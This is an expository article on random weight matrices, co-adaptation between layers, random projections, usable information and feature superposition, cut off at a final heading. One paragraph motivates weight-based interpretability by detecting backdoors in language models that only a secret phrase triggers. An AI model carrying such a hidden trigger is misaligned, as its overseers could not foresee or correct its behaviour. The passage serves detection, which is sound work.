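# Why a random weight matrix carries information only for a network adapted to it

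## What does it mean to say that a random weight matrix carries information?

An artificial neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of numbers called a weight matrix. These matrices start with random values. Training changes some values much more than others, and a matrix can end up so close to its starting point that it still looks random, but the network may depend on it. If later layers have adjusted to its particular values, replacing it with another random matrix of the same kind breaks the network, even though nothing in the two matrices themselves marks one as better. Researchers who examine weights to work out what a network does can easily mistake such a matrix for leftover noise.

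### Layers, starting values and training

A layer takes a list of numbers x (a vector), multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a vector of offsets b, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to each entry of the result:

y = φ(Wx + b)

A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, write a whole classifier this way, as matrices and offsets alternating with nonlinearities. Without the nonlinearities, a stack of matrices would be no more powerful than one layer, because applying two matrices in a row is equivalent to applying a single matrix.

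Let R be the matrix of one layer and V the matrix of the next. Ignoring offsets, the two layers compute x → φ(Vφ(Rx)), where φ is the nonlinearity. Without a nonlinearity between them, V and R combine into the single matrix VR. This product does not determine V and R, because for any invertible matrix Q, the pair VQ⁻¹ and QR has the same product. Many different pairs of matrices therefore give the same result, but a matrix from one pair will generally not work with a matrix from another.

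Random initialization means drawing each entry of a matrix independently from a fixed distribution, without using the data. The distribution usually has mean zero and a variance inversely proportional to the width of the layer, which keeps signals from exploding or dying out as they pass through many layers. In a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with variance 1/1,000, a typical entry is about 0.03 in size.

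Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights together. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data, and each step moves the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, give the step as

α(n+1) = α(n) − τ∇L(α(n))

where α(n) lists all the weights after n steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and τ is the step size. Two consequences of this formula matter here. Since every step adds something to what was there before, plain gradient descent leaves a final matrix that equals the random starting matrix plus the sum of all the updates; where the updates are small, the random part dominates. And the gradient for one matrix depends on the current values of the others. A change in V can alter the loss only by way of the vectors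 that R delivers to V, so the training of V depends on the particular R in front of it.

Many networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes x + f(x) instead of f(x). Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, use them throughout, so each layer receives the sum of the original input vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding its result. Because a residual connection lets the input bypass the layer, a matrix inside the layer is rarely the only channel through which a signal can pass, as it would be in a plain chain of layers.

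### Singular values and singular vectors

Any matrix amounts to a rotation (possibly with a reflection), then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. The singular value decomposition gives a set of perpendicular input directions, a matching set of perpendicular output directions, and the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector when mapping it from each input direction to its matching output direction. The directions are called singular vectors, and the factors are called singular values. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes the singular vectors as the directions that a component of a network reads from and writes to, and each singular value as the strength of the link between a pair.

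A large random matrix also has singular values, and the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts their distribution. For a big square matrix with the scaling above, they range from near 0 to about 2, spaced so closely that none stands apart, and the singular vectors point in arbitrary directions. When researchers say that a trained matrix looks random, they usually mean that most of its singular values still follow this distribution. Training often pushes a few of them beyond the upper edge, and those few are a natural place to look for what the network has learned.

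### The claim

The claim is that a random matrix R carries information only for a reader V that fits it. The reader, or decoder, is the later part of the network that computes something from R's output. V fits R if their composite map is correct. R and V are co-adapted when training or deliberate construction has adjusted them to each other's particular values, so that replacing only one of them makes the composite map wrong.

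"Carries information" can mean two things. In the first sense, R carries information about its input if different inputs produce different outputs, because the input could then in principle be recovered from the output. R can have this property regardless of what follows it. In the second sense, R carries information if something downstream can use its output. This is usable information, and it is defined only relative to a specified class of readers, such as all linear maps, all networks of a certain size, or the single matrix V that comes next. The claim concerns usable information, where the only reader considered is the one the network has.

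### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a two-layer linear network has to triple the first coordinate of a two-dimensional vector and leave the second unchanged. The matrix for this task is T = diag(3, 1). Let the first layer be a rotation R by 50 degrees, an angle drawn at random without regard to the task. The second layer must undo the rotation and then apply T, so it must be V = TR⁻¹.

R has the rows (0.64, −0.77) and (0.77, 0.64), and V has the rows (1.93, 2.30) and (−0.77, 0.64). R maps the input (1, 0) to (0.64, 0.77), and V maps that to (3, 0), the correct answer.

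If we replace R with R′, a rotation by 140 degrees, and leave V unchanged, R′ maps the input (1, 0) to (−0.77, 0.64), and V maps that to (0, 1). The network should have tripled the signal on the first coordinate, but it moved the signal to the second coordinate without amplifying it. The input (0, 1) should stay the same, but it becomes (−3, 0).

| First matrix | Second matrix | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
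|---|---|---|---|
| R, rotation by 50° | V = TR⁻¹ | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| R′, rotation by 140° | V = TR⁻¹ | (0, 1) | (−3, 0) |
| R′, rotation by 140° | V′ = TR′⁻¹ | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |

Swapping R for R′ loses no information. Both matrices are rotations, so they preserve every length and angle, both of their singular values are 1, and the input can be recovered perfectly from either output. A new reader V′ = TR′⁻¹, with rows (−2.30, 1.93) and (−0.64, −0.77), fully corrects the error caused by the swap. R and R′ therefore carry the same usable information if the reader can be any linear map, but only R serves the task if the reader must be V.

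The fit is in V's entries. V's first row is three times (0.64, 0.77), the direction to which R sends the first input axis, and its second row is the direction to which R sends the second. V therefore contains a copy of R's random numbers. R contains nothing about the task, neither the factor 3 nor the choice of axis, and would be the same if the task had been to shrink the first coordinate. But the network fails without R, since setting R to zero makes the output (0, 0) for every input.

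Someone who examined V alone would also go wrong, though less obviously. The network amplifies only its first input. V's singular values, 3 and 1, are the right stretching factors, but V triples the direction (0.64, 0.77), which would naturally suggest that the network amplifies a mixture of its two inputs. The mixture is an artefact of R and disappears in the product VR.

How well the network fits a replacement matrix depends on how far the replacement is from R. If the two differ by an angle δ, the output for (1, 0) is (3 cos δ, sin δ), so an error of 10 degrees gives (2.95, 0.17), which many tasks would tolerate. A random replacement may well be that close in two dimensions, but it almost never is in the high-dimensional spaces that real networks use. This is because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.03. The 90-degree turn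 between R and R′ is therefore close to the typical case in those spaces.

The example is also idealized because it uses a rotation. An ordinary random matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, but a rotation preserves all lengths, so the only thing that can go wrong is a mismatch between the two matrices. It omits nonlinearities too. With a ReLU between the two matrices, R would map the input (−1, 0) to (−0.64, −0.77), the ReLU would set both entries to zero, and no reader could recover the signal.

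In a transformer's residual stream, however, no nonlinearity prevents the corresponding change. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before, even though the individual numbers in those matrices would all change. Rotating just one of the matrices would generally change the model's behavior, and corresponds to putting R′ in front of the old V. The closest equivalent in trained networks is resetting a single layer to random values. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) used such resets to test how much a network depends on each of its layers.

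### Why the question arises

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) describe mapping a network's parameters to such algorithms as the field's ultimate goal. Their method, parameter decomposition, splits the weights into pieces that should each correspond to one mechanism. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the most ambitious form of this hope, which is to read a network the way one reads a computer program. Weights are the obvious thing to read because they stay the same whatever the input, while activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, change with every input.

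Studying weights directly also has practical advantages. Activation-based methods need a dataset to run through the model, and Gentile and colleagues object that the resulting explanations inherit that dataset's biases. *Weight Oracles* (2026), which proposes training language models to interpret the weights of other networks, raises the safety concern that activation-based methods cannot detect a hidden behaviour unless the investigator already knows which inputs to try. They would miss a backdoor that only a secret phrase triggers, even though the weights that implement it are always present.

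Work on pruning, which removes weights to make networks smaller, is especially prone to looking for structure in a matrix and treating the rest as residue. Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues model a trained weight matrix as a random part plus a structured part that grows during training, and they treat singular values below the Marchenko-Pastur edge as probably coming from the random part. They assert that "the random components of the weight layers do not contain any valuable information", and conclude that these components can be removed without loss of accuracy. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (2025) makes the same division and models the random part as noise independent of the signal.

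The rotation example shows why the conclusion does not follow from the model. A random starting matrix is independent of the training data and, at first, of every other matrix in the network. Training can end its independence from the other matrices, because a later layer receives the output of the whole matrix, including the random part, and may come to compensate for that part or use it, as V does with R. So whether randomly drawn numbers act as noise depends on what the rest of the network does with them.

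Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues are more careful in the 2026 successor to this work. They call the split into signal and randomness a modelling device and do not claim that every direction below the edge is noise. Their pruning guarantee relies on bounding how much the removed part changes the network's final scores, after its effect has passed through the later layers. Applying this standard requires knowing V. In the two-dimensional network, it rules out discarding R, because removing R turns (3, 0) into (0, 0).

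## Does a random projection keep information that no later layer can read?

A random projection R can preserve information even if no later layer learns to decode its output. Whether the input can be recovered in principle, and whether distances and angles between inputs survive, depend only on R and its inputs. The claim that R carries information only for a network adapted to it is true if carrying information means that a particular later layer can use the output, and the answer then varies with the layer.

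### Shannon information

The mutual information I(X; Y) between two variables is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Claude Shannon's definition puts no limit on how much computation an observer may need to work out Y from X. If the random matrix R is injective, meaning that no two inputs share an output, then X and RX determine each other, so I(RX; Y) = I(X; Y) for any Y, such as an image's label.

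Xie (2026) notes in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* that a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with at least as many outputs as inputs is injective with probability 1. A square one fails only if one column lies in the span of the others, which has probability zero. A random deep network that stacks several such matrices, with an invertible nonlinearity such as tanh between them, also loses no information.

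If R has n inputs and only m < n outputs, it has a null space of n − m dimensions. Adding a null-space vector to the input leaves the output unchanged, so no later layer can recover that part of the input. But the inputs that occur may not fill the whole space. Suppose each input is k-sparse, meaning that at most k of its n entries are nonzero. If two different k-sparse inputs x and x′ had the same output, then R(x − x′) would be zero. Since x − x′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, some set of at most 2k columns of R would be linearly dependent. In a Gaussian matrix with 2k rows, any 2k columns are independent with probability 1. R therefore separates all k-sparse inputs once it has 2k outputs, however large n is.

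Separating inputs is much easier than recovering them. With n = 10,000 and k = 10, 20 outputs are enough to separate all sparse inputs, but a naive search for the right input would have to check about 3 × 10³³ sets of positions, and a small rounding error could make it choose the wrong set. Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that stable recovery needs on the order of k log(n/k) outputs, which here is about 69 times a constant. With that many outputs, efficient algorithms can find x with an error proportional to the noise.

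Finite sets of inputs are even easier to separate, because one random row w gives every member of the set a different number w·x with probability 1. The prompts up to a given length form such a set. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard text-generating transformers with smooth nonlinearities almost surely give different prompts different vectors at the last position, at random initialization and after any finite number of training steps. The gap between two prompts' vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first option.

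Their algorithm, SIPIT, reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens (word pieces) from the internal vectors of GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. At each position, it runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the token whose vector matches. This requires the model's weights and the vectors at every position of one layer, but no trained decoder, so full knowledge of the weights can replace one. However, the vectors of different prompts can be very close together. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest of 100,000 sampled prompts were only 0.001 apart.

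A ReLU makes injectivity harder because it sets negative values to zero. Within any region of inputs where the same neurons stay active, the layer is linear and only the active rows contribute, so injectivity requires every input direction to activate at least n rows, where n is the number of inputs. A typical direction activates half the rows, so somewhat more than 2n outputs are enough for most inputs, but injectivity depends on the direction that activates the fewest. Xie proves that large Gaussian layers without offsets change sharply from almost certainly not injective to almost certainly injective as the ratio of outputs to inputs passes a threshold. The proof places this threshold between 4 and 7, and numerical estimates put it near 6.698. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) had already shown that injectivity fails below about 3.4. A designed layer needs a ratio of only 2, because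 it can output ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and subtracting the second from the first gives x.

Even below the threshold, an input that activates n or more rows can be recovered exactly, because the outputs of those rows form a linear system with one solution. In a random layer that expands its input fourfold, as many transformer layers do, a typical input activates about 2n rows, and collisions occur only in rare directions. So the layer's width, its nonlinearity and the inputs determine how much Shannon information survives, whether or not a later layer has learned to decode the output.

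### Distances and angles

An injective map can still squash some inputs so close together that noise makes them indistinguishable. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma shows that a random projection avoids this for any fixed, finite set of points if it has enough outputs. *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2010) gives a version, due to Dasgupta and Gupta, with an explicit constant. Take any N points and an error ε between 0 and 1. If

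m ≥ 24 ln N / (3ε² − 2ε³)

then there is a linear map f to m dimensions such that every pair of points u and v satisfies

(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖²

A suitably scaled Gaussian matrix is such a map with positive probability. For 10,000 points and ε = 0.2, the numerator is 221.0 and the denominator is 0.104, so 2,126 outputs are enough. The original dimension does not enter the formula, so the same number is enough whether the points have 5,000 dimensions or 5 million. The 20% applies to squared distances, so the distances themselves change by at most about 11%. Allowing the distances to change by 20% lowers the requirement to 749 outputs.

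The proof starts with a single pair of points. After projection, the squared distance between them is the original squared distance times an average of m squared standard normal variables. This average is close to 1, and the probability that it differs from 1 by more than ε falls exponentially in m. The proof then adds up the failure probabilities for all the pairs, about 50 million here. At 2,126 outputs the sum is just under 1, so the lemma guarantees only that some matrices work. At 2,657 outputs the same calculation guarantees that a single random draw works with 99% probability.

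Choosing the matrix to suit the points would not help much in the hardest cases. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved for nearly the full range of ε that some sets of N points need on the order of ε⁻² log N dimensions under any map, even a nonlinear one. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, settled the remaining cases. On the order of ε⁻² log(2 + ε²N) dimensions is enough for a linear map fitted to the points, but this is substantially fewer only when the permitted error ε is so small that log(2 + ε²N) is far below log N. Many real datasets are easier than these worst cases, and a fitted map can use far fewer dimensions for them.

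Some methods can use the preserved distances without learning anything about R. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. It would work about as well on projected data as on the original data, for almost any draw of R. But if we replaced R with R′ after storing the examples, the classifier would compare new vectors from R′ with stored vectors from R. The distances between them would be meaningless because each matrix preserves distances only among its own outputs, and the two matrices don't share a coordinate system.

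A random ReLU layer does change angles, but predictably. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between two inputs, the cosine after a wide, fully connected random ReLU layer is approximately

ρ′ = (√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ)ρ) / π

as Nachum, Hązła and colleagues report in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*. Perpendicular inputs come out 71 degrees apart. A second layer reduces the angle to 60 degrees and a third to 53, so a deep random network gradually draws all its inputs together. The formula is strictly increasing, so pairs keep their order from most to least similar.

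Nachum and colleagues found that a single random convolutional ReLU layer, which slides small filters across an image, nearly preserves the angles between natural images, whereas a fully connected layer shrinks them. For images of Gaussian noise, both kinds of layer shrink the angles in the same way. For black-and-white images, they bound the change in angle by the perimeter of the region that two images share, which is short when the shapes are large and smooth. None of these results involves a later layer.

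### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give usable information an exact definition. They fix a family 𝒱 of permitted readers (a set, unlike the matrix V). Each reader f receives x and returns a probability distribution over the values of Y. The uncertainty that remains is the average loss of the best reader in the family:

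H_𝒱(Y | X) = inf over f in 𝒱 of E[−log f[x](y)]

H_𝒱(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the readers receive no input. Predictive V-information is the difference:

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

The family 𝒱 must let a reader ignore its input, so the result is never negative. If 𝒱 contains every possible reader, the definition gives Shannon's mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, the definition gives the variance in Y that linear regression can explain.

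Computation can increase this quantity, although it can never increase Shannon information. The data processing inequality states that I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t, because an observer with unlimited computing power could calculate t(X) from X. A restricted reader may be unable to do this, since applying f to t(X) is the same as applying f∘t to X, and f∘t may lie outside 𝒱. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It determines the plain text, so the two have the same Shannon information about the message's topic. But a language-processing program can learn almost nothing about the topic until the message is decrypted, because the program cannot do the decryption itself.

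An invertible random matrix R does not change how much information a linear readout can use. If f is linear, so is f∘R, and multiplying by R⁻¹ recovers f. The same set of predictions is therefore available before and after R.

The result is different if V is the only reader, as the two-dimensional network shows. Let its two inputs be independent, with mean zero and variance 1, and let Y be the correct output (3x₁, x₂), whose total variance is 10. Let 𝒱 contain only V and constant guesses, and let each reader's loss be its squared error, up to a constant. Always guessing zero gives an average loss of 10. V makes no error on the output of R, so the usable information is 10 nats (like bits, but with natural logarithms). On the output of R′, V returns (−3x₂, x₁), with an average squared error of 20, which is worse than guessing zero. The best reader in the family therefore ignores its input,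 and the usable information is 0. If 𝒱 contains every linear map, R and R′ both give 10 nats.

Model stitching, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained layer, is an intermediate case between a single fixed reader and all linear readers. In the two-dimensional network, a stitcher that rotates by 90 degrees from R′ back to R would repair the mismatch. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that the extra loss left by the best stitcher measures the usable information missing from the replacement. The paper also compares 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image networks. In every case, the layers appeared more similar as the permitted maps widened from rotations to rotations with rescaling, and then to all affine maps (linear maps plus an offset). Two layers that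 differ greatly for one reader can therefore be nearly equivalent for another.

A family of readers can also be too powerful to be informative. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested nonlinear maps that match a language model's internal vectors to the steps of a proposed algorithm. On a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence, maps fitted to randomly initialised models achieved a perfect match, even though the models could not do the task. This match is poor evidence that those models implement the algorithm, because the fitted maps can supply the missing computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) instead measures how much structure limited observers can learn from data, without specifying a task. In a finished network, the reader and the task are both fixed, so neither has to be chosen.

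### Reconstructing images from untrained networks

Experiments with frozen random encoders show how much information a trained decoder can recover. In *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2017) assigned random weights to the convolutional layers of two image classifiers, VGG16 and AlexNet. They trained a decoder by gradient descent to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the output of a chosen layer. Training minimized squared pixel error and ran for up to 200,000 steps of 32 images each. For comparison, they also trained decoders on versions of both networks that had already learned to classify images.

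Random VGG16 was easier to decode than trained VGG16. Its decoders learned faster and made smaller errors on held-out images, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. He and colleagues compared the two architectures at the third layer, where the difference for AlexNet was very small. They suggest that training for classification discards details that do not affect the label. But the design made the random encoders easy to decode. An input image has 154,587 numbers, and only VGG16's last block, the fifth, outputs fewer, with 115,200. The networks also used a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero.

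Other work also found that images can be reconstructed better from a random classifier than from a trained one. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) applied standard inversion techniques to VGG and judged the images recovered from random weights to be better than those from trained weights. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) added an encoder trained for reconstruction to the comparison. This encoder allowed much better reconstructions than the untrained classifier, which did better than the trained one. A decoder can therefore recover a lot of information from a random encoder, but less than from an encoder trained to preserve the information used for reconstruction.

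In *Decoding Projections From Frozen Random Weights in Autoencoders*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Thomas, Ramani and colleagues trained decoders on frozen random image encoders. They used three datasets, six sizes for the compressed representation and 28 ways of initializing the weights. They conclude that random weights capture the broad structure of an image, and recommend such encoders as baselines for judging trained ones. Their conclusion is weaker than a claim of exact recovery, and does not imply that fine detail survives compression.

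*Binary autoencoder with random binary weights* (2020) compares how much information about the input reaches the hidden layer and the output of a network whose weights and activations are all 0 or 1. The mutual information between the input and the hidden layer is highest when many hidden units are active, but between the input and the output it is highest when few are. Choosing the encoder that keeps the most Shannon information in the hidden layer would therefore reduce the information that reaches the output.

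One experiment by He and colleagues seems to contradict the claim about usable information. They left the decoder random too, so neither part had adapted to the other, and could still make out contours in images reconstructed from the first three blocks of VGG16. The outlines were very rough in images reconstructed from the fourth block. In tests over 30 random networks and 50 images, a shallower version produced better reconstructions as they increased the number of channels (separate filters applied in parallel) from 4 to 2,048.

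Their theory explains why this works without adaptation. In a slightly modified network with infinitely many channels, the output no longer depends on which random weights were drawn. Each output pixel becomes proportional to a weighted root-mean-square average of the brightness of the input pixels around it. Where neighbouring pixels are similar, the output looks like a blurred version of the original without its colour. An unadapted decoder can therefore recover features that nearly every random draw transmits in the same way, but a decoder has to fit the particular draw to recover details whose encoding depends on it.

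## How does a later layer learn to read a random projection?

A decoder learns to fit a particular random matrix R through ordinary gradient descent, although it receives only R's outputs. Each update to the decoder's weights depends on those outputs, so R's values build up in the weights during training. The derivation is simplest when both layers are linear and R stays fixed.

### R's values accumulate in the reader

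Let R have n inputs and m outputs, and let V be a trainable matrix that reads Rx. The network should compute Tx for some target matrix T, and the loss is half the average squared error:

L(V) = ½ E‖VRx − Tx‖²

For a single input, let h = Rx be the vector that V receives and e = VRx − Tx the error in the output. A small increase in the entry of V in row i and column j changes output i by h_j times that increase, so the derivative of the loss with respect to this entry is e_i h_j. Together these derivatives form the matrix ehᵀ, where ᵀ denotes the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. Substituting hᵀ = xᵀRᵀ and averaging over the inputs gives

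∇L(V) = (VR − T)SRᵀ

where S = E[xxᵀ] is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which have mean zero.

Every update to V therefore has Rᵀ as its last factor. If V starts at zero, then after any number of steps V = MRᵀ for some matrix M, so each row of V is a weighted sum of R's columns, with weights determined by the data and the task. In the earlier two-dimensional network, with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, one step of size 1 takes V from zero to TRᵀ. If R is a rotation, this equals TR⁻¹, the exact solution.

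If V starts at random values V₀, training adds MRᵀ to them. When R has more outputs than inputs, its output vectors span only n of the m dimensions, and training never changes the part of V₀ that acts on the other m − n. With four times as many outputs as inputs, about three quarters of V₀ stays unchanged. This part has no effect while R is in place, but a replacement matrix R′ would send signals into those dimensions, and V₀ would turn them into random output.

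The factor Rᵀ appears in the gradient for any differentiable loss, not just squared error, and with any further layers after V. The derivative of the loss with respect to V's output replaces e, and hᵀ is still xᵀRᵀ. The Adam optimizer computes its updates from the same gradient but rescales each entry separately, so the updates no longer have exactly this form.

Networks can also adapt to a random matrix that carries errors backward. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, sends errors to earlier layers through the transpose of the later weights. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, replaced this transpose with a fixed random matrix B. At first, the hidden layer's updates were about perpendicular to those from backpropagation, but the angle soon shrank. In a linear network, the updates add information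 about B to the first layer's weights. B then affects the hidden activity, which moves the next layer's weights toward Bᵀ. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019) describes the forward matrices as becoming roughly proportional to the transposes of the feedback matrices. Lillicrap and colleagues' network misclassified 2.1% of handwritten digits, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation.

### The least-squares solution

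V stops changing when the gradient is zero. Starting from V = 0, gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to

V* = TSRᵀ(RSRᵀ)⁺

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions that it doesn't map to zero. If R has at least as many outputs as inputs and the inputs vary in every direction, this simplifies to

V* = T(RᵀR)⁻¹Rᵀ

S has dropped out, and V*R = T exactly. The reader first applies Rᵀ, then corrects for R's uneven stretching, then performs the task.

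If R has fewer outputs than inputs, VR can respond only to the m input directions that R keeps. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) analyses such a network, with a fixed random matrix and a trained linear readout, and notes that some error is unavoidable when the target depends on other directions. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the network loses an average of 1 − m/n of the target's variance. When inputs are correlated, V can use what R kept to estimate part of what R discarded, so V then depends on S as well as R.

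V also learns only the columns of R whose input coordinates are nonzero in the training data. In one setting of the model that Sous and Winer study, input coordinate j is nonzero in a fraction 1/j² of examples. Their formula predicts that 10,000 examples will activate only about 177 different coordinates. The other columns of R never affect V's training, so if V started at zero, it contains no information about them.

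### Learning speed and noise

The cost of reading R depends on its singular values. Multiplying V's update by R gives a rule for the error of the composite map, E = VR − T:

E(t+1) = E(t)(I − τSRᵀR)

where τ is the step size. If S is the identity, each step multiplies the error along a direction that R stretches by s by 1 − τs². Weakly stretched directions shrink slowly, and strongly stretched ones limit the step size, because the error grows once τs² exceeds 2.

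*The smallest singular value of a random rectangular matrix* (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2008) shows that for large random matrices whose entries have variance 1/m, the smallest singular value approaches 1 − √(n/m) and the largest approaches 1 + √(n/m). At an input-to-output ratio n/m of 1/4, these limits are 0.5 and 1.5. The eigenvalues of RᵀR are the squares of the singular values, so they range from 0.25 to 2.25, and the condition number of RᵀR, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, is 9. The best fixed step size for gradient descent is then 0.8. With it, the slowest-shrinking error falls by 20% per step and drops below 1% of its initial value after 21 steps.

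Noise becomes a problem for the same reason. If V receives Rx plus independent noise of equal variance in every entry, an exact reader has to divide by s to restore the signal, which also divides the noise by s. At a ratio of 1/4, the noise in the weakest direction doubles. The table shows both effects as R approaches a square matrix, for a reader that restores the input (T = I).

| Inputs per output | Singular values | Condition number of RᵀR | Steps to cut the slowest error to 1% | Noise amplification in the weakest direction |
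|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 9 | 21 | 2 |
| 0.64 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 81 | 187 | 5 |
| 0.81 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 361 | 832 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 to 1.99 | about 39,000 | about 90,000 | about 100 |

Noise grows much less in most directions than in the weakest one. For a Gaussian R, the noise variance averaged over all directions grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − n/m), which is 1.33 when n/m is 1/4 and 50 when it is 0.98.

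For a square matrix with this scaling, Rudelson and Vershynin put the smallest singular value on the order of 1/m, or about 0.001 at a width of 1,000. A few spare outputs make the worst draws very rare. A bound in *Condition Numbers of Gaussian Random Matrices* (2008) implies that a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has less than a 4% chance of a condition number above about 64,000. With nine more outputs, the chance of exceeding even 6,500 is below 1 in 10 billion. *Moment bounds for condition numbers and singular values* (2026) proves that the average condition number stays bounded as Gaussian matrices grow, provided that the ratio of inputs to outputs approaches a limit below 1.

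Gradient descent can avoid some of this noise amplification. Early in training, V is close to a multiple of TRᵀ, which barely uses the weak directions and so barely amplifies their noise. Stopping early preserves some of this protection but leaves the weak directions partly unread. Training with the noise present has a similar effect. If the noise has variance σ² and the inputs have variance 1, the best reader multiplies each direction by s/(s² + σ²) instead of 1/s, and largely ignores directions where s is far below σ.

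Limited data can cause the same trouble even when R is well conditioned, because V learns from the matrix of R's outputs on the training examples, and that matrix can be poorly conditioned. Sous and Winer found that test loss peaks when V has just enough weights to fit the training data. Early stopping or a penalty on large weights smooths out the peak.

### Reading 10,000 features from 1,000 dimensions

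When R compresses its input, no linear reader can recover every input, but a reader matched to R can still recover sparse ones. Suppose a network represents 10,000 features, such as topics a text might mention, in 1,000 dimensions. R assigns each feature i a random vector rᵢ of length 1. An input activates 10 features, each with strength 1, and the network adds their vectors to form y.

The reader Rᵀ computes a score for every feature by taking the dot product of y with that feature's direction:

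rᵢ·y = xᵢ + (sum of rᵢ·rⱼ over the other active features j)

Here xᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise. The sum is interference from the other active features. Each dot product has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√1000, or about 0.03. For an inactive feature, the sum has ten such terms, so the score has mean 0 and standard deviation √(10/1000) = 0.1. For an active feature, it has nine, so the score has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.095.

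A threshold of 0.5 separates active from inactive features almost perfectly. An inactive feature crosses it only when the interference is at least five standard deviations above average, which happens about 3 times in 10 million if the interference is roughly normal. With 9,990 inactive features, about one input in 350 produces a false alarm, and missed features are far rarer.

In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) proves a more cautious bound for features of any strength between −1 and 1. In this example, the bound gives at most a 7.5% probability that any score is wrong by 0.5 or more. The number of dimensions it requires grows in proportion to the number of active features times the logarithm of the number of possible features. Vompa also simulated smaller cases, with 40,000 trials each, and the normal approximation closely matched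 the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

Noise reduces the same margin. If every entry of y contains independent noise with standard deviation 0.1, the total noise is as strong as the signal, and the standard deviation of the scores rises from 0.1 to 0.14. The reader then produces about two false alarms per input.

These figures describe typical inputs. If the ten features that overlap most with a given inactive feature were all active, their combined interference would be about 1.06, more than a typical active feature scores. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that protecting against every such combination requires a number of dimensions that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. Adding an offset and a nonlinearity to the reader doesn't help much.

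In their analysis, reading a feature works when the dot product of its reading direction with its own representation direction is near 1, and the dot products with other features' representation directions are near 0. The representation directions can be strongly correlated, as long as the reading directions compensate. When Rᵀ supplies the reading directions, these dot products are the entries of RᵀR, which has ones on its diagonal and small random values elsewhere.

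If we instead read the same vector y with the transpose of an independent matrix R′, the scores of active and inactive features both have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so no threshold can tell them apart. The ten highest-scoring features would include an active one in only about 1% of cases, as often as ten features picked at random. The vector y is unchanged, so we can still read it with Rᵀ.

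Training on squared error produces a reader close to a scaled-down Rᵀ. The interference in Rᵀ's 10,000 scores adds up to a squared error of about 100, whereas always outputting zero would give an error of only 10. If an offset accounts for the features' average level, the best linear reader is therefore roughly 0.1Rᵀ. Active features then score about 0.1, with interference of about 0.01, so a threshold of 0.05 works as well as 0.5 did before. This reader's squared error is only 10% lower than that of always outputting zero, but applying the threshold identifies the active features almost perfectly.

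### Replacing R after V has adapted

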